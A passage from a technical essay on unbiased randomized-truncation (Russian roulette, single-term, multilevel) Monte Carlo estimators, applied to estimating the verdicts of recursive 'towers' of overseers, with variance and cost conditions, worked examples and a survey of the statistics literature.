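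*Monte Carlo Matrix Calculation with Punched Card Machines* (Opler, 1951) explains the Forsythe and Leibler procedure as a game with urns. Each urn holds numbered balls, which determine the next urn to draw from, and some "stop balls", which end the game. The player scores only for the last urn, and divides the total score by the number of games and by the probability of stopping. In modern terms, this is a single-term estimator. Forsythe and Leibler thought their procedure "best suited for a human computer with a table of random digits", and Opler adapted it to punched card machines.

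Herman Kahn studied nuclear particles passing through a shield. A simulation follows each particle through its collisions until the shield absorbs it, reflects it or lets it through, and most of the computation can go to particles that will contribute little to the answer. Kahn and Mann describe a remedy called "Russian roulette", and credit the idea and the name to von Neumann and Ulam. The program kills an unpromising particle with some probability and gives it extra weight if it survives. It can also split a promising particle into several lighter ones. Unlike the urn game, this method directs effort based on how the simulation is going.

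Researchers in other fields then borrowed the trick or rediscovered it. Beatson and Adams list uses in neutron transport, ray tracing and several branches of statistics. In *On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* (2015), for example, Lyne, Girolami and colleagues took the trick from physics to handle statistical models with a constant that nobody can compute.

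McLeish gives a more general method, which turns any sequence of approximations whose averages converge into an unbiased estimator with an estimate of its own error. In one test, he solved x³ = 1 by Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess. He started from a random point between −2 and 3, always took at least four steps, and then continued with probability 3/4 after each one. The average over 100,000 runs was 1.0023. He also works through sequences of the form b + a × r^n, which include the running example (b = 0.9, a = −0.4 and r = 0.5). This part of the mathematics applies unchanged to a tower, although the statisticians were not writing about overseers.

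Rhee and Glynn (2012), in *A New Approach to Unbiased Estimation for SDE's*, independently reached the same estimator and worked out when it is efficient. They studied stochastic differential equations, which describe quantities that change partly at random, such as share prices. A simulation moves forward in small time steps, and any finite step size leaves some bias. They showed that, for suitable simulation methods, N can be given a distribution that keeps both the variance and the average amount of computation finite. The error of the average then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the computation. Rhee roughly estimated that one more correct digit takes 100 times as much computation at that rate, compared with 1,000 times for the simplest biased method. Their later paper, *Unbiased Estimation with Square Root Convergence for SDE Models* (2015), identifies the best distribution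 for N.

### The link with multilevel Monte Carlo

Multilevel Monte Carlo, which Michael Giles applied to stochastic differential equations in 2008, also adds up corrections, but the user fixes the deepest level m instead of choosing it at random. Each correction up to m is estimated by averaging separate samples. Shallow corrections get many samples because they vary a lot and take little compute, while deep ones take more compute but need only a few samples because they are usually small. An engineer with a noisy tower might use 100 samples of Y_0, 40 of Δ_1, 15 of Δ_2 and 5 of Δ_3, and add the four averages.

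Her estimate would have an average of Y_3, which is 0.85 in the running example, so some bias remains. Rhee and Glynn describe their own method as going a step further by eliminating bias rather than only controlling it. Vihola (2015) explains in *Unbiased Estimators and Multilevel Monte Carlo* that averaging many single-term estimates also spreads samples over levels, as multilevel Monte Carlo does, except that the number at each level is random and there is no deepest level. Vihola also constructs unbiased estimators that, under general conditions, come as close as one likes to the efficiency of multilevel Monte Carlo.

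Rhee and Glynn compared their method with multilevel Monte Carlo, without tuning the distribution of N, and got mixed results. For a standard model of share prices and a target error of 1%, their method needed about 291,000 random draws and multilevel Monte Carlo needed about 94,000. For a second model, often used for interest rates, their method needed 564,000 and multilevel Monte Carlo needed 1.1 million.

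If the verdicts are fixed numbers, neither method is worth the trouble for a tower that settles as quickly as the running example. Ten levels give 0.8996, and the remaining bias is rarely worth removing. Random depth is more attractive when we don't know how quickly the tower settles, and so can't tell how large m should be. But a poor choice of s can make the variance infinite, so it still helps to know something about the corrections.

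The two approaches also combine well, and McLeish and Vihola both allow for a guaranteed number of levels followed by a random tail. If the engineer always runs the first three levels and tosses a coin only after that, the Russian roulette estimator returns 0.85 with probability 1/2, 0.90 with probability 1/4, 0.95 with probability 1/8, and so on. The average is still 0.9, but seven runs in eight are now within 0.05 of it.

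## When are the variance and the cost both finite?

Randomized truncation gets the right average by giving a weight of 1/s^n to a correction that a run reaches with probability s^n. A small s keeps runs short, but the weights grow quickly and the variance may be infinite. Raising s keeps the weights smaller, but the average run may then need infinite computation when each overseer consults several others. *Beyond Communication Overhead* describes such methods as ways to "transduce bias into variance", a trade that is worthwhile only if the variance and the average computation are both finite.

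### The variance of each estimator

The variance of an estimate is its *second moment*, which is the average of its square, minus the square of its average. Squaring the Russian roulette estimator Z gives a product for every pair of corrections. A run contains both Δ_i and a deeper Δ_j only if it reaches level j, so the probability P(N ≥ j) cancels one of the two weights and leaves Δ_i × Δ_j/P(N ≥ i). All the corrections after level i add up to Y − Y_i, so

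E[Z²] = Σ [Δ_i² + 2Δ_i × (Y − Y_i)]/P(N ≥ i)
= Σ [(Y − Y_(i−1))² − (Y − Y_i)²]/P(N ≥ i),

where Y_(−1) = 0. This agrees with the second moment that Rhee and Glynn derive. If the verdicts vary from run to run, each square in the formula becomes an average. Kahalé (2019), in *Optimal unbiased estimators via convex hulls*, rearranges the result as

Var(Z) = Var(Y) + Σ [1/P(N ≥ n+1) − 1/P(N ≥ n)] × E[(Y − Y_n)²]

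and proves that the variance is finite exactly when this sum is.

In the running example the verdicts are fixed numbers, so Var(Y) = 0. Let D be the distance between the base answer and the limit verdict, and suppose each level shrinks the distance by exactly c. With continuation probability s, Kahalé's formula becomes

Var(Z) = D² × (1 − s)/(s − c²) if s > c²,

and the variance is infinite if s is c² or less. The reason is that each new level multiplies the squared distance by c² and the weight by 1/s, so the terms of the sum shrink only if c²/s is below 1.

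The single-term estimator has second moment Σ E[Δ_n²]/P(N = n), and it also needs s above c². For the running example, D = 0.4 and c = 0.5, so s must be above 0.25. The last three columns of this table give the average number of overseers in the deepest tower that a run uses, for branching factors of 1 (a chain), 2 and 5:

| s | Variance, Russian roulette | Variance, single-term | Overseers, b = 1 | Overseers, b = 2 | Overseers, b = 5 |
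|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | infinite | infinite | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | infinite | infinite | 1.3 | 2 | infinite |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.051 | 1.7 | 5 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 2 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 4 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 2.3 | 10 | infinite | infinite |

As s grows, Russian roulette keeps improving because it always includes the early corrections and gives them weights close to 1, while the single-term estimator gets worse because it rarely draws the base answer and has to give it a large weight when it does. The better choice also depends on how the corrections are correlated. Beatson and Adams prove that, within their family of estimators, Russian roulette has the lowest variance when the corrections are uncorrelated, and the single-term estimator has the lowest variance under the worst possible correlations. In the running example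 every correction is positive, so a deep Russian roulette run adds up many large terms of the same sign.

### The cost threshold

Suppose every overseer consults b others, so that level n contains b^n overseers. A run reaches that level with probability s^n, so the average size of its deepest tower is

1 + bs + (bs)² + (bs)³ + … = 1/(1 − bs) if bs < 1,

and infinite otherwise. With b = 2 and s = 0.4, this is 5 overseer calls. Russian roulette also needs the verdicts of all the shallower towers, and running each of those from scratch would raise the average to 8.3 calls, but this does not change which values of s give a finite cost.

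So finite variance requires s > c², and finite cost requires s < 1/b. Some s satisfies both only if c² < 1/b, or equivalently

c²b < 1.

With c = 0.5 and a branching factor of 2, the variance and the cost are both finite when s is between 0.25 and 0.5. With a branching factor of 5, no value of s works, because s would have to be above 0.25 and below 0.2.

The threshold restates a condition published by Rhee and Glynn, who consider approximations whose average squared error falls as 2^(−2rn) while the cost doubles with each level n. They stop at a random level N, with P(N ≥ n) proportional to 2^(−γn), and find that the variance is finite if γ < 2r and the cost is finite if γ > 1. In the notation of a tower, c = 2^(−r), b = 2 and s = 2^(−γ), so the conditions become s > c² and s < 1/b. Both can hold only if c²b < 1, which real overseers may or may not satisfy.

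Noise can make the condition harder to meet, because the condition depends on the average squared distance between Y_n and Y in individual runs. In the yes-or-no version of the running example, with random choices shared between towers, this distance is 0.5 × 0.5^n. It halves at each level, whereas the squared distance between the approval probabilities falls by a factor of four. So s must be above 0.5, and even b = 2 is too many. This is a reason to ask overseers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, provided they can give sensible ones.

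### No other stopping distribution avoids the threshold

Tossing the same coin at every level is only one way to choose a depth. Perhaps a distribution with a different shape could make both quantities finite when c²b is 1 or more. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality rules this out for any scheme that draws the depth independently of the verdicts and adds or omits whole levels. (Truncating branches separately is a different scheme.)

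Write q_n for P(N ≥ n), t_n for the cost of level n, and v_n for the amount by which level n reduces the squared distance to the limit. Then, summing over all levels from 1 onward,

(Σ √(v_n × t_n))² ≤ (Σ v_n/q_n) × (Σ t_n × q_n).

For fixed verdicts, the first factor on the right is Var(Z) + D², and the second is the average cost of every level after the base. The left side does not depend on the stopping distribution. If the distance shrinks as c^n and level n costs b^n, the terms inside the sum on the left are proportional to (c√b)^n. When c²b is 1 or more, these terms do not shrink, so the left side is infinite and at least one factor on the right must be infinite too. The same argument works for the single-term estimator, with Δ_n² in place of v_n and P(N = n) in place of q_n.

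When c²b is below 1, the inequality also gives the best distribution. Its two sides are equal if q_n is proportional to √(v_n/t_n), which is multiplied by c/√b at each level. This ratio is the geometric mean of the two bounds, c² and 1/b. With c = 0.5 and b = 2, it is 0.354, which happens to be the continuation probability that Rhee and Glynn used in their experiments.

It minimizes the product of variance and average cost, a standard measure of efficiency because averaging k runs divides the variance by k and multiplies the cost by k. But the formula is reliable only for the deeper levels. Zheng, Pan and Wang (2023), in *Optimal distributions for randomized unbiased estimators with an infinite horizon*, assume that the limit verdict's own variance is larger than the average squared distance from the base answer to the limit. This assumption fails when verdicts have little or no noise. If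 they have none, no distribution is best, because each additional guaranteed level multiplies the variance by c² and the cost by about b, which lowers their product.

Kahalé's method covers the cases in between. It plots the squared distance remaining after each level against the total computation so far, and uses the lower boundary of the points to decide how many levels to guarantee and how quickly to stop after that. Suppose b = 2 and every verdict in the running example has random error with the same standard deviation, 0.1. The method gives a tower that always runs to level 3, continues to level 4 with probability 0.48, and continues after that with probability 0.35 at each level. The average run uses about 41 overseer calls and has a variance of 0.021, for a product of 0.86. Tossing a coin with s = 0.4 from the start gives a product of 3.25, which means nearly four times as much computation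 for the same precision.

An engineer would have to estimate these quantities from pilot runs. Zheng and colleagues find that it is typically enough to estimate a small number of levels and use a geometric tail for the rest. He and Zheng study the single-term estimator, for which the best P(N = n) is √(E[Δ_n²]/(E[Y]² + k × t_n)), with the constant k chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. They prove that, when the number of levels is fixed, the efficiency lost to estimation error falls at least as fast as one over the number of pilot samples. Small estimation errors do little harm because the product of variance and cost is flat near its minimum.

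Some towers settle more slowly than any c^n. If the distance to the limit is 1/(n + 1), for example, a coin with any fixed s gives infinite variance, because s^n eventually falls much faster than the squared distance. A chain can still have finite variance and cost if its stopping distribution has a heavier tail. Beatson and Adams consider corrections that shrink as 1/n^p when reaching level n costs n, and draw level n with probability proportional to 1/n^(p+1/2). The variance and cost are then both finite if p is above 3/2. The corrections in the example are about 1/n², so p = 2 and the condition is met.

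### What infinite variance looks like

An estimator with infinite variance can give results that look reassuringly consistent. Suppose the engineer uses Russian roulette in the running example with s = 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.25. The estimate is then 0.5 × 5^N, so 90% of runs return 0.5, 9% return 2.5, 0.9% return 12.5, and 0.09% return 62.5. The average is still 0.9, but much of it comes from runs she will probably never see.

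If she does 100 runs, there is a 37% chance that none goes deeper than level 1. Such a batch typically averages 0.68, with an estimated *standard error* (the standard deviation of the average) of 0.06. The true limit of 0.9 is nearly four standard errors higher. If one run reaches level 3, the average rises to about 1.3.

More runs help less than she would expect. With 1,000 runs, she again has a 37% chance of missing all the runs that go past a certain level, this time those that reach level 3 or deeper. If she does, her average is typically 0.79 and the estimated standard error is 0.04. Ten times as many runs should have cut the standard error by a factor of about 3.2, but it fell by less because a deeper level started to appear and raised the sample variance from 0.33 to 1.57. A sample variance that keeps rising with the number of runs is a warning sign, but a stable one doesn't rule out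 a problem, because the sample may be too small to include the rare, deep runs.

Similarly, with b = 5 and s = 0.3, the variance in the running example is finite but the expected cost is infinite. 70% of runs use only one overseer, but about one in 15,000 reaches level 8, which alone contains 390,625 overseers. Somebody would probably stop such a run early, which would bias the estimate. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2024), in *When are Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimators More Preferable than Biased Ones?*, call this bias "due to impatience". They also find that dividing a correction by a very small probability makes the single-term estimator less numerically stable when N is exceptionally large.

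Choosing the cap beforehand is better. Wang and colleagues analyze a version of the single-term estimator that never draws a level deeper than L, where L depends on the required accuracy. *Optimal Quantum Speedups for Repeatedly Nested Expectation Estimation* (2026) also caps the level, for averages that depend on other averages, with a cap proportional to the logarithm of 1/ε for a target error ε. The capped estimator has the same bias as a fixed tower of depth L, although most runs are much shorter. When c²b is above 1, a cap still makes the variance and cost finite, but they grow as the cap rises. Vihola mentions another option, due to Rhee and Glynn, of keeping the variance finite and accepting an infinite average cost. The efficiency can then come close to that of multilevel Monte Carlo.

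### Comparison with a fixed depth

In the running example, a chain of depth 5 is 0.0125 below its limit and takes six overseer calls. Russian roulette with s = 0.5 needs 0.32/0.0125² = 2,048 runs to reduce its standard error to 0.0125. Those runs take about 4,100 calls, even if each run reuses its earlier work. The single-term estimator needs only 64 runs, but they still take far more calls than running the chain once.

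The comparison would be the same for other towers with fixed verdicts. Adding a level to a fixed-depth tower multiplies its error by c and its computation by about b. To reduce the error as much by averaging, the engineer needs 1/c² times as many runs. Deepening the tower therefore takes less computation than averaging whenever b < 1/c², which is equivalent to c²b < 1. So whenever the variance and computation of randomized truncation are both finite, a fixed depth needs less computation once the target error is small enough, provided that the verdicts carry no noise and the engineer knows how deep to go.

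Both provisos matter. If the verdicts are noisy, the engineer may have to average many runs anyway. At a fixed depth she would pay for the full tower every time, whereas with randomized truncation most runs are shallow. Wang and colleagues work out how the cost grows as the target error shrinks. For a noisy tower with c = 0.5 and b = 2, and noise in the corrections that shrinks as fast as the corrections themselves, their results imply that halving the error multiplies the cost as follows:

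| Method | Total computation | Time until the slowest processor finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth, averaged over runs | 8 times | 2 times |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo on one processor | 4 times | 4 times |
| Randomized truncation | 4 times | about 2.5 times |
| Randomized truncation with a capped depth | 4 times | 2 times |

The times apply when there are enough processors to do all the runs at once. Randomized truncation has no advantage over multilevel Monte Carlo in total computation, but it is easier to spread across processors. The capped version does best on both time and total computation, but it has a small bias.

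Removing bias is also worthwhile when someone wants an average over many cases. Suppose the engineer wants the average limit verdict for 10,000 programs that all behave like the running example, and can make an average of two overseer calls per program. A fixed tower of depth 1 would give an average that is 0.2 too low, and checking more programs would not reduce that error. One Russian roulette run per program with s = 0.5 also uses two calls on average, and the resulting average has a standard error of 0.0057. The estimate for any single program would be nearly useless, but the errors mostly cancel in the average.

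The last case is when nobody knows how quickly the tower settles. With an unbiased estimator of finite variance, the engineer can update a confidence interval as the runs come in and stop when it is narrow enough. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary multilevel Monte Carlo requires estimates of several constants, whereas the randomized version only requires that the variance of the corrections falls faster than their cost rises. But the engineer still needs a rough upper bound on c to choose a safe s, and if she guesses too low, her confidence interval will be misleading, as described above.

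### Planning the depths together

If the engineer plans many runs, she does not have to draw each depth independently. With s = 0.5, about half of the runs should stop at level 0, a quarter at level 1, and so on. She can arrange for this to happen, using what statisticians call *stratification*. In one of Vihola's versions, called residual sampling, she gives each level its expected number of runs, rounded down, and draws the depths of the leftover runs at random. In another, she divides the distribution into slices of equal probability, one per run, and draws one depth from each.

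With 1,024 runs and s = 0.5, the second version sends exactly 512 runs to level 0, 256 to level 1, and so on, up to one run at level 9. Only the remaining run stops at a random level, which is 10 or deeper. For Russian roulette in the running example, the standard error falls from 0.018 to 0.0006. But the gain in efficiency is partly illusory, because 512 of the runs produce the same unaided guess, and a single tower of depth 10 has an error of 0.0004. Repeating runs is useful only if the verdicts are noisy.

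Vihola proves that neither version has a higher variance than the plain average of the same number of runs, and both have the same expected cost. As the number of runs grows, the random depths contribute negligible variance, leaving only the noise in the verdicts. For the single-term estimator, the variance per run tends to Σ Var(Δ_n)/P(N = n), which is zero when the verdicts are fixed.

Three of Vihola's four tests used standard financial models, and the gains in those were small. The fourth used an artificial model in which the average values differed more between successive levels, and there the new single-term versions were 13 to 16 times as efficient as independent draws. A tower whose verdicts change a lot with depth but vary little between runs would resemble the fourth test more than the others.

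Stratification makes it harder to calculate a confidence interval, because the runs are no longer independent. Zheng and Glynn (2017), in *A CLT for Infinitely Stratified Estimators, with Applications to Debiased MLMC*, solve this for a variant that draws the depths independently, then weights each group of runs by its known probability instead of its observed share. In their option-pricing tests, this cut the variance by up to 50%, and intervals meant to contain the true price 90% of the time did so in 88% to 91% of trials. The variant is slightly biased in small samples because it counts any depth that no run reached as zero. Vihola's guarantees assume that the plain estimator already has finite variance, so stratification does not remove the c²b threshold.

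## What changes when each overseer consults several others?

Truncating whole levels fails in the running example if each overseer consults five others, because c²b is then 1.25. But the overseers form a tree, so a run can stop on some branches and continue on others. When the overseers average the verdicts they receive, stopping branch by branch works for any c below 1. When they combine verdicts nonlinearly, for example by taking the highest, noise in the lower verdicts causes bias, and removing that bias takes more work as depth increases.

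In the running example, suppose each overseer reports 0.45 plus half the average of the b verdicts below her. The limit verdict is still 0.9.

### Sharing questions and random choices

The corrections of a noisy tower shrink only if the shallower and the deeper tower share their questions and their overseers' random choices. This sharing is called *coupling*. Glynn (2016) says in *Recent Developments in Randomized MLMC* that the success of randomized multilevel methods depends on the quality of the coupling.

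Suppose b = 5 and each overseer's report includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the engineer runs towers of depth 3 and depth 4 separately, the average squared difference between their verdicts is 0.022, and it stays above 0.021 however many levels she adds to both. If she instead reuses the shallower tower's questions and random errors, and changes only whether its lowest overseers consult others, the average squared difference is 0.0006 and falls by a factor of about four with each further level. She could do this with language models by saving the subquestions and fixing the random seed, but she couldn't reproduce a human overseer's random errors.

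*Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization* (Şen, Hu and Kuhn, 2026) couples its trees by reusing every sample from the smaller tree in the larger one. *Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo* (Meunier, Reisinger and Zhang, 2025) estimates the long-run cost of decisions. It evaluates a deep and a shallow estimate at the same randomly drawn situation, but uses separate samples below that point. Partial coupling like this can be enough because both estimates approach the same limit, so the difference between them still shrinks.

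Follow-up questions can break the coupling. Suppose an overseer asks how likely it is that a program's parser is sound. She then asks about error handling if the answer is above 0.5, and about memory use otherwise. An extra level at the bottom might change the first answer from 0.49 to 0.51. She would then ask about error handling instead of memory use, with a different subtree beneath the question, and her verdict may change sharply.

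The chance of such a jump is roughly proportional to the change in the first answer, but the size of the jump does not shrink with that change. So each level multiplies the average squared correction by about c instead of c², and the condition for truncating whole levels becomes cb < 1. In the running example, this rules out even b = 2. The engineer could avoid this by having overseers ask all their questions before reading any answers, but good investigators often choose their next question based on the previous answer.

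### Stopping branch by branch

Suppose each overseer decides separately, for each of her b subquestions, whether to ask it. She asks with probability q and multiplies the answer by 1/q. If she doesn't ask, she counts the answer as zero. The overseers below her do the same. Let B_i be 1 if branch i continues and 0 if it does not, and let Z_i be the report from that branch. The top overseer reports

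Z = 0.45 + 0.5 × (average of B_i × Z_i/q over the b branches).

Since B_i/q averages 1, E[Z] = 0.45 + 0.5 × E[Z], which gives 0.9.

Each overseer consults bq others on average, so if bq is below 1, the tree has 1/(1 − bq) overseers on average, by the same sum as for whole levels.

For the variance, note that each branch has a share c/b in the report above it, and that the branches are independent. So

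Var(Z) = (c²/b) × [(Var(Z) + E[Z]²)/q − E[Z]²].

The variance appears on the right multiplied by c²/(bq). If that factor is 1 or more, the variance is infinite. Otherwise,

Var(Z) = E[Z]² × c²(1 − q)/(bq − c²).

Both quantities are finite when bq is between c² and 1. Some q satisfies this whenever c is below 1, no matter how many others each overseer consults. Wider branching doesn't rule this out because each branch also counts for less in the average.

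With b = 5 and q = 0.1, the average run uses 2 overseer calls and the variance is 0.729. The weights happen to cancel in this case, because each consulted overseer adds exactly her own report to the one above (0.5 × 1/5 × 10 = 1). The estimate is therefore 0.45 times the number of overseers in the tree:

| Overseers in the tree | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
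| 3 | 0.09 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| 5 or more | 0.08 | 2.25 or more |

The size of the tree has variance bq(1 − q)/(1 − bq)³. Its standard deviation here is 1.9, but it grows quickly as bq approaches 1. With q = 0.18, the average tree has 10 overseers and the standard deviation is 27. The product of the estimate's variance and the average compute is lowest at a q of about 0.13, but it is only 16% higher at q = 0.1.

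Using a better stand-in for the missing answers reduces the variance more. Suppose an overseer counts a skipped answer as the base answer, 0.5, and a received answer Z_i as 0.5 + (Z_i − 0.5)/q. The average is still 0.9, but the variance falls to 0.144 because it is proportional to the squared distance between the stand-in and the limit.

This scheme also tolerates noise well. If each overseer makes an independent error with variance σ², the variance of the estimate rises by σ²/(1 − c²/(bq)), which is 2σ² in the example. The runs don't need to be coupled, because the estimate never subtracts one from another. But the overseers do have to combine answers linearly, so an overseer can't choose her next question according to whether the last answer was above 0.5.

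### The random-walk method and unequal weights

Von Neumann and Ulam's method for linear equations does nearly the same thing, but follows only one branch at a time. The equations have the form x = Hx + f, where H_ij is the weight that overseer i gives to overseer j's verdict and f_i is overseer i's own contribution. A random walk moves from i to j with probability P_ij, and each move multiplies the walk's weight by H_ij/P_ij. The estimate is the weighted sum of the contributions along the walk. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) adds an absorbing state so that the walk can end, which works like the stop balls in Opler's urns.

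*Multi-way Monte Carlo Method for Linear Systems* (Wu and Gleich, 2016) shows that the variance is finite if the matrix with entries H_ij²/P_ij has a spectral radius below 1. This means that repeatedly multiplying any list of numbers by the matrix shrinks it to zero. In a tower of averaging overseers, H_ij is c/b. If the walk continues with probability s and picks one of the b branches at random, P_ij is s/b, and the condition becomes c²/s < 1. This is the branch-by-branch condition with s in place of bq.

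With s = 0.5, the walk also averages 2 calls, and its variance is only 0.405 because its length varies less than the size of the tree. Following a single path is also the natural choice in debate.

Wu and Gleich warn that the variance can easily be infinite even when the underlying series converges. Suppose an overseer adds 0.7 times a supporter's verdict and subtracts 0.5 times a critic's. If both verdicts are off by the same amount, hers is off by only 0.2 times as much, so the tower's verdicts converge quickly. Randomly stopping each branch separately removes this cancellation. If the overseer consults fewer than one other on average, the factor that multiplies the variance is always above (0.7 + 0.5)² = 1.44, however she divides the probability between the two branches.

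Truncating whole levels works here if the verdicts have no noise, since c²b is only 0.08. Wu and Gleich's remedy is to change the transition probabilities from step to step. It works exactly when the matrix of absolute weights has a spectral radius below 1, so it fails here, where the radius is 1.2.

### Why nonlinear rules turn noise into bias

Suppose an overseer receives two estimates of the probability that a program has a bug, and reports the higher one. The true probability is 0.6, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. She then reports 0.8 three times in four and 0.4 otherwise, for an average of 0.7, so her report is biased upward even though each estimate is unbiased.

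Thresholds have the same problem. If an overseer's rule is to approve whenever the probability of approval at the level below is above 0.5, and that probability is 0.6, she should always approve. But if she sees only one yes-or-no answer from that level, she approves 60% of the time.

In *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) prove that applying the rule to unbiased but noisy estimates gives an average that is too high when the rule curves upward and too low when it curves downward. Repeating the whole calculation does not correct this error if each inner estimate still uses the same number of samples. In their tests, the result then converged to the wrong value.

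One of those tests involved a clinic that treats a patient only if the estimated chance of success is above 0.35. The clinic wants to know how many patients it will treat, and estimating each patient's chance means averaging over unknowns such as the response to chemotherapy. An engineer has the same problem if she wants to know how many of her programs a tower would pass at some threshold.

Some nonlinear rules are easier to estimate without bias. If a program is acceptable only when all of several subclaims hold, an overseer might multiply their probabilities. The average of a product of independent estimates is the product of their averages, so multiplying causes no bias if each estimate comes from a separate run. Using the same run twice does cause bias. With the branch-by-branch estimates above, Z² averages 1.54, while the product of two separate runs averages the correct 0.81. Even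 with separate runs, the variance grows as more estimates are multiplied. The product of five has the correct average of 0.59, but its variance is 8.3.

Rainforth and colleagues use the same trick for powers, so it covers the majority rule 3x² − 2x³, which needs three independent estimates of x. They also treat the case where the outer variable has only a few values. If an overseer draws her subquestion from a short list, she could estimate the answer to each subquestion on the list separately and reuse it, and the error would fall at the ordinary rate.

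Whether there is bias to remove depends on what the tower is meant to compute. If the tower is defined so that each overseer sees three yes-or-no answers and follows the majority, running a finite tower gives an unbiased sample of its verdict. Bias arises when the overseers are supposed to use exact probabilities, or when randomized truncation replaces the answers with weighted estimates.

In the first of these cases, the obvious method is for every overseer to average many samples from below before applying her rule. Rainforth and colleagues' analysis implies that, with D averages nested inside the outermost one, halving the error takes about 2^(D+2) times as many samples in total if the rules are smooth, and up to 4^(D+1) times as many if they have kinks, as a maximum does. With D = 4, those factors are 64 and 1,024, compared with four for an ordinary average.

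### Removing the bias from one rule

*Unbiased Monte Carlo for Optimization and Functions of Expectations via Multi-Level Randomization* (Blanchet and Glynn, 2015) removes this bias by randomizing the number of samples. Suppose an overseer's rule is to square the probability of approval from the level below, which is 0.5, so the correct result is 0.25. If she squares the share of approvals among 1, 2 or 4 answers, the results average 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125. These averages approach 0.25, so she can randomly truncate the sequence as she would the verdicts of a tower.

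She draws a random N and collects 2^(N+1) answers. She applies her rule to the average of all the answers, to the average of the odd-numbered ones, and to the average of the even-numbered ones. The correction is the first result minus the mean of the other two. She divides the correction by the probability of drawing that N, then adds the rule applied to one fresh answer. In the example, the corrections average −0.125, −0.0625, −0.03125 and so on, which add up to −0.25, so her final result averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

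Splitting the answers into odd and even halves is a form of coupling. For a smooth rule, the main part of the error cancels, and the average squared correction falls by a factor of four each time the sample doubles. Each "level" here doubles the number of answers rather than adding a layer of overseers. The arithmetic is still the same as for a tower with c = 0.5 and b = 2, and Blanchet and Glynn recommend the same continuation probability, 0.354.

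The analysis assumes that the rule grows at most linearly, that it is twice continuously differentiable near the true average, and that the samples have a finite sixth moment. Taking the maximum satisfies the smoothness condition if one option is truly the best. If two options tie, the average squared correction only halves each time the number of samples doubles. Then c²b = 1, which is exactly at the threshold, and no continuation probability works.

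An older approach for smooth rules is to randomly truncate the rule's Taylor series. Blanchet, Chen and Glynn (2015), in *Unbiased Monte Carlo Computation of Smooth Functions of Expectations via Taylor Expansions*, say that this typically increases the variance. Chopin, Crucinio and Singh (2024), in *Towards a turnkey approach to unbiased Monte Carlo estimation of smooth functions*, develop the approach for logarithms and reciprocals and set its parameters automatically. Reciprocals could matter for an overseer who uses Bayes' rule, which involves dividing by a probability that she may only be able to estimate.

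### READ and the cost of depth

*Optimal randomized multilevel Monte Carlo for repeatedly nested expectations* applies Blanchet and Glynn's method at every layer, using an estimator called READ ("Recursive Estimator for Arbitrary Depth"). An overseer at the bottom gives one sample. Every other overseer draws her own N, collects 2^N independent estimates from the layer below, and combines them using the odd and even halves. Her estimate is unbiased because the ones she collects are, and the same reasoning applies at each layer up to the top.

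In a real tower, this would mean asking the same overseer for up to three verdicts on one question, based on three versions of the evidence. A language model could start afresh each time, but a person would remember the earlier versions.

If all the rules have bounded second derivatives and the bottom samples have a finite moment of order 2^(D+1), READ has finite variance and uses a finite amount of computation on average. Probabilities always meet the moment condition because they are bounded. Halving the error then takes four times as much computation for any fixed D. For rules with kinks, READ is still unbiased, but the paper proves only that moments below the second are finite. The variance may therefore be infinite, though the error still falls at nearly the same rate. The analysis assumes continuous rules, so it does not cover hard thresholds.

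These rates conceal a constant that depends on D. If an overseer in layer d draws N from a geometric distribution with parameter r_d (so her continuation probability is 1 − r_d), a run uses on average

r_0/(2r_0 − 1) × r_1/(2r_1 − 1) × … × r_(D−1)/(2r_(D−1) − 1)

samples. For smooth rules, the top r_0 can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75, but the upper limit is 0.603 for the next layer and 0.547 for the one after that. The limits tighten because the correction for a smooth rule depends on squared errors from below. To have a finite variance at the top, the estimates one layer down need a finite fourth moment, those below them a finite eighth moment, and so on. The theorem's limits imply at least this many samples per run:

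| Nested averages D | Minimum average samples per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 295 |
| 5 | 6,800 |

Each further layer multiplies the minimum by a factor about twice as large as the previous layer's. The variance can also grow with depth. In a test on option prices, where the rule is a maximum, 5 million runs gave a standard error of 0.008 with D = 3 and 0.065 with D = 4, while the total number of samples rose from 69 million to 236 million. READ still used far fewer samples than ordinary nested sampling, which used more than 120 billion for D = 3 and overestimated the price.

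Şen and colleagues accept some bias in order to handle kinks. They limit how many times each overseer can double her sample, which keeps the variance finite and leaves a bias that falls exponentially as the limit rises. The computation needed for a target error ε is then proportional to 1/ε² times log(1/ε) raised to the power 2D. For smooth rules, the logarithmic factor disappears. But their bound on the variance still contains a constant factor for every layer, so the method still takes a lot of computation at great depth.

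Random sample sizes may not be essential either. The READ paper suggested that ordinary multilevel Monte Carlo could not easily handle more than one nested average. *Optimal Quantum Speedups for Repeatedly Nested Expectation Estimation* has since given a version that works for any fixed D. Each layer receives an error target and runs a predetermined number of trials at each sample size.

### Nonlinear towers without a bottom

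READ's guarantee holds for each fixed D, but its constants grow with D, so it does not extend to an infinite tower. The paper leaves infinite depth as an open problem, but suggests that one could cut the tower at a depth of about log(1/ε) if the influence of deep layers fades exponentially. It does fade this way in a contracting tower, but with the minimum work per layer in the table above, the total work would grow faster than any fixed power of 1/ε.

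Meunier and colleagues do better on one infinite nonlinear problem, in which the cost of an action depends on a soft minimum (a smoothed version of the minimum) of the costs of the actions available next. Those costs depend on the actions after them, and so on without end, with each step discounted by a factor γ. Their method is a form of multilevel Monte Carlo that stops at a finite depth based on the target error ε. If it estimates each soft minimum by plugging in a noisy average, the total computation grows faster than any power of 1/ε. If it uses Blanchet and Glynn's unbiased method instead, the expected computation grows as a fixed power of 1/ε.

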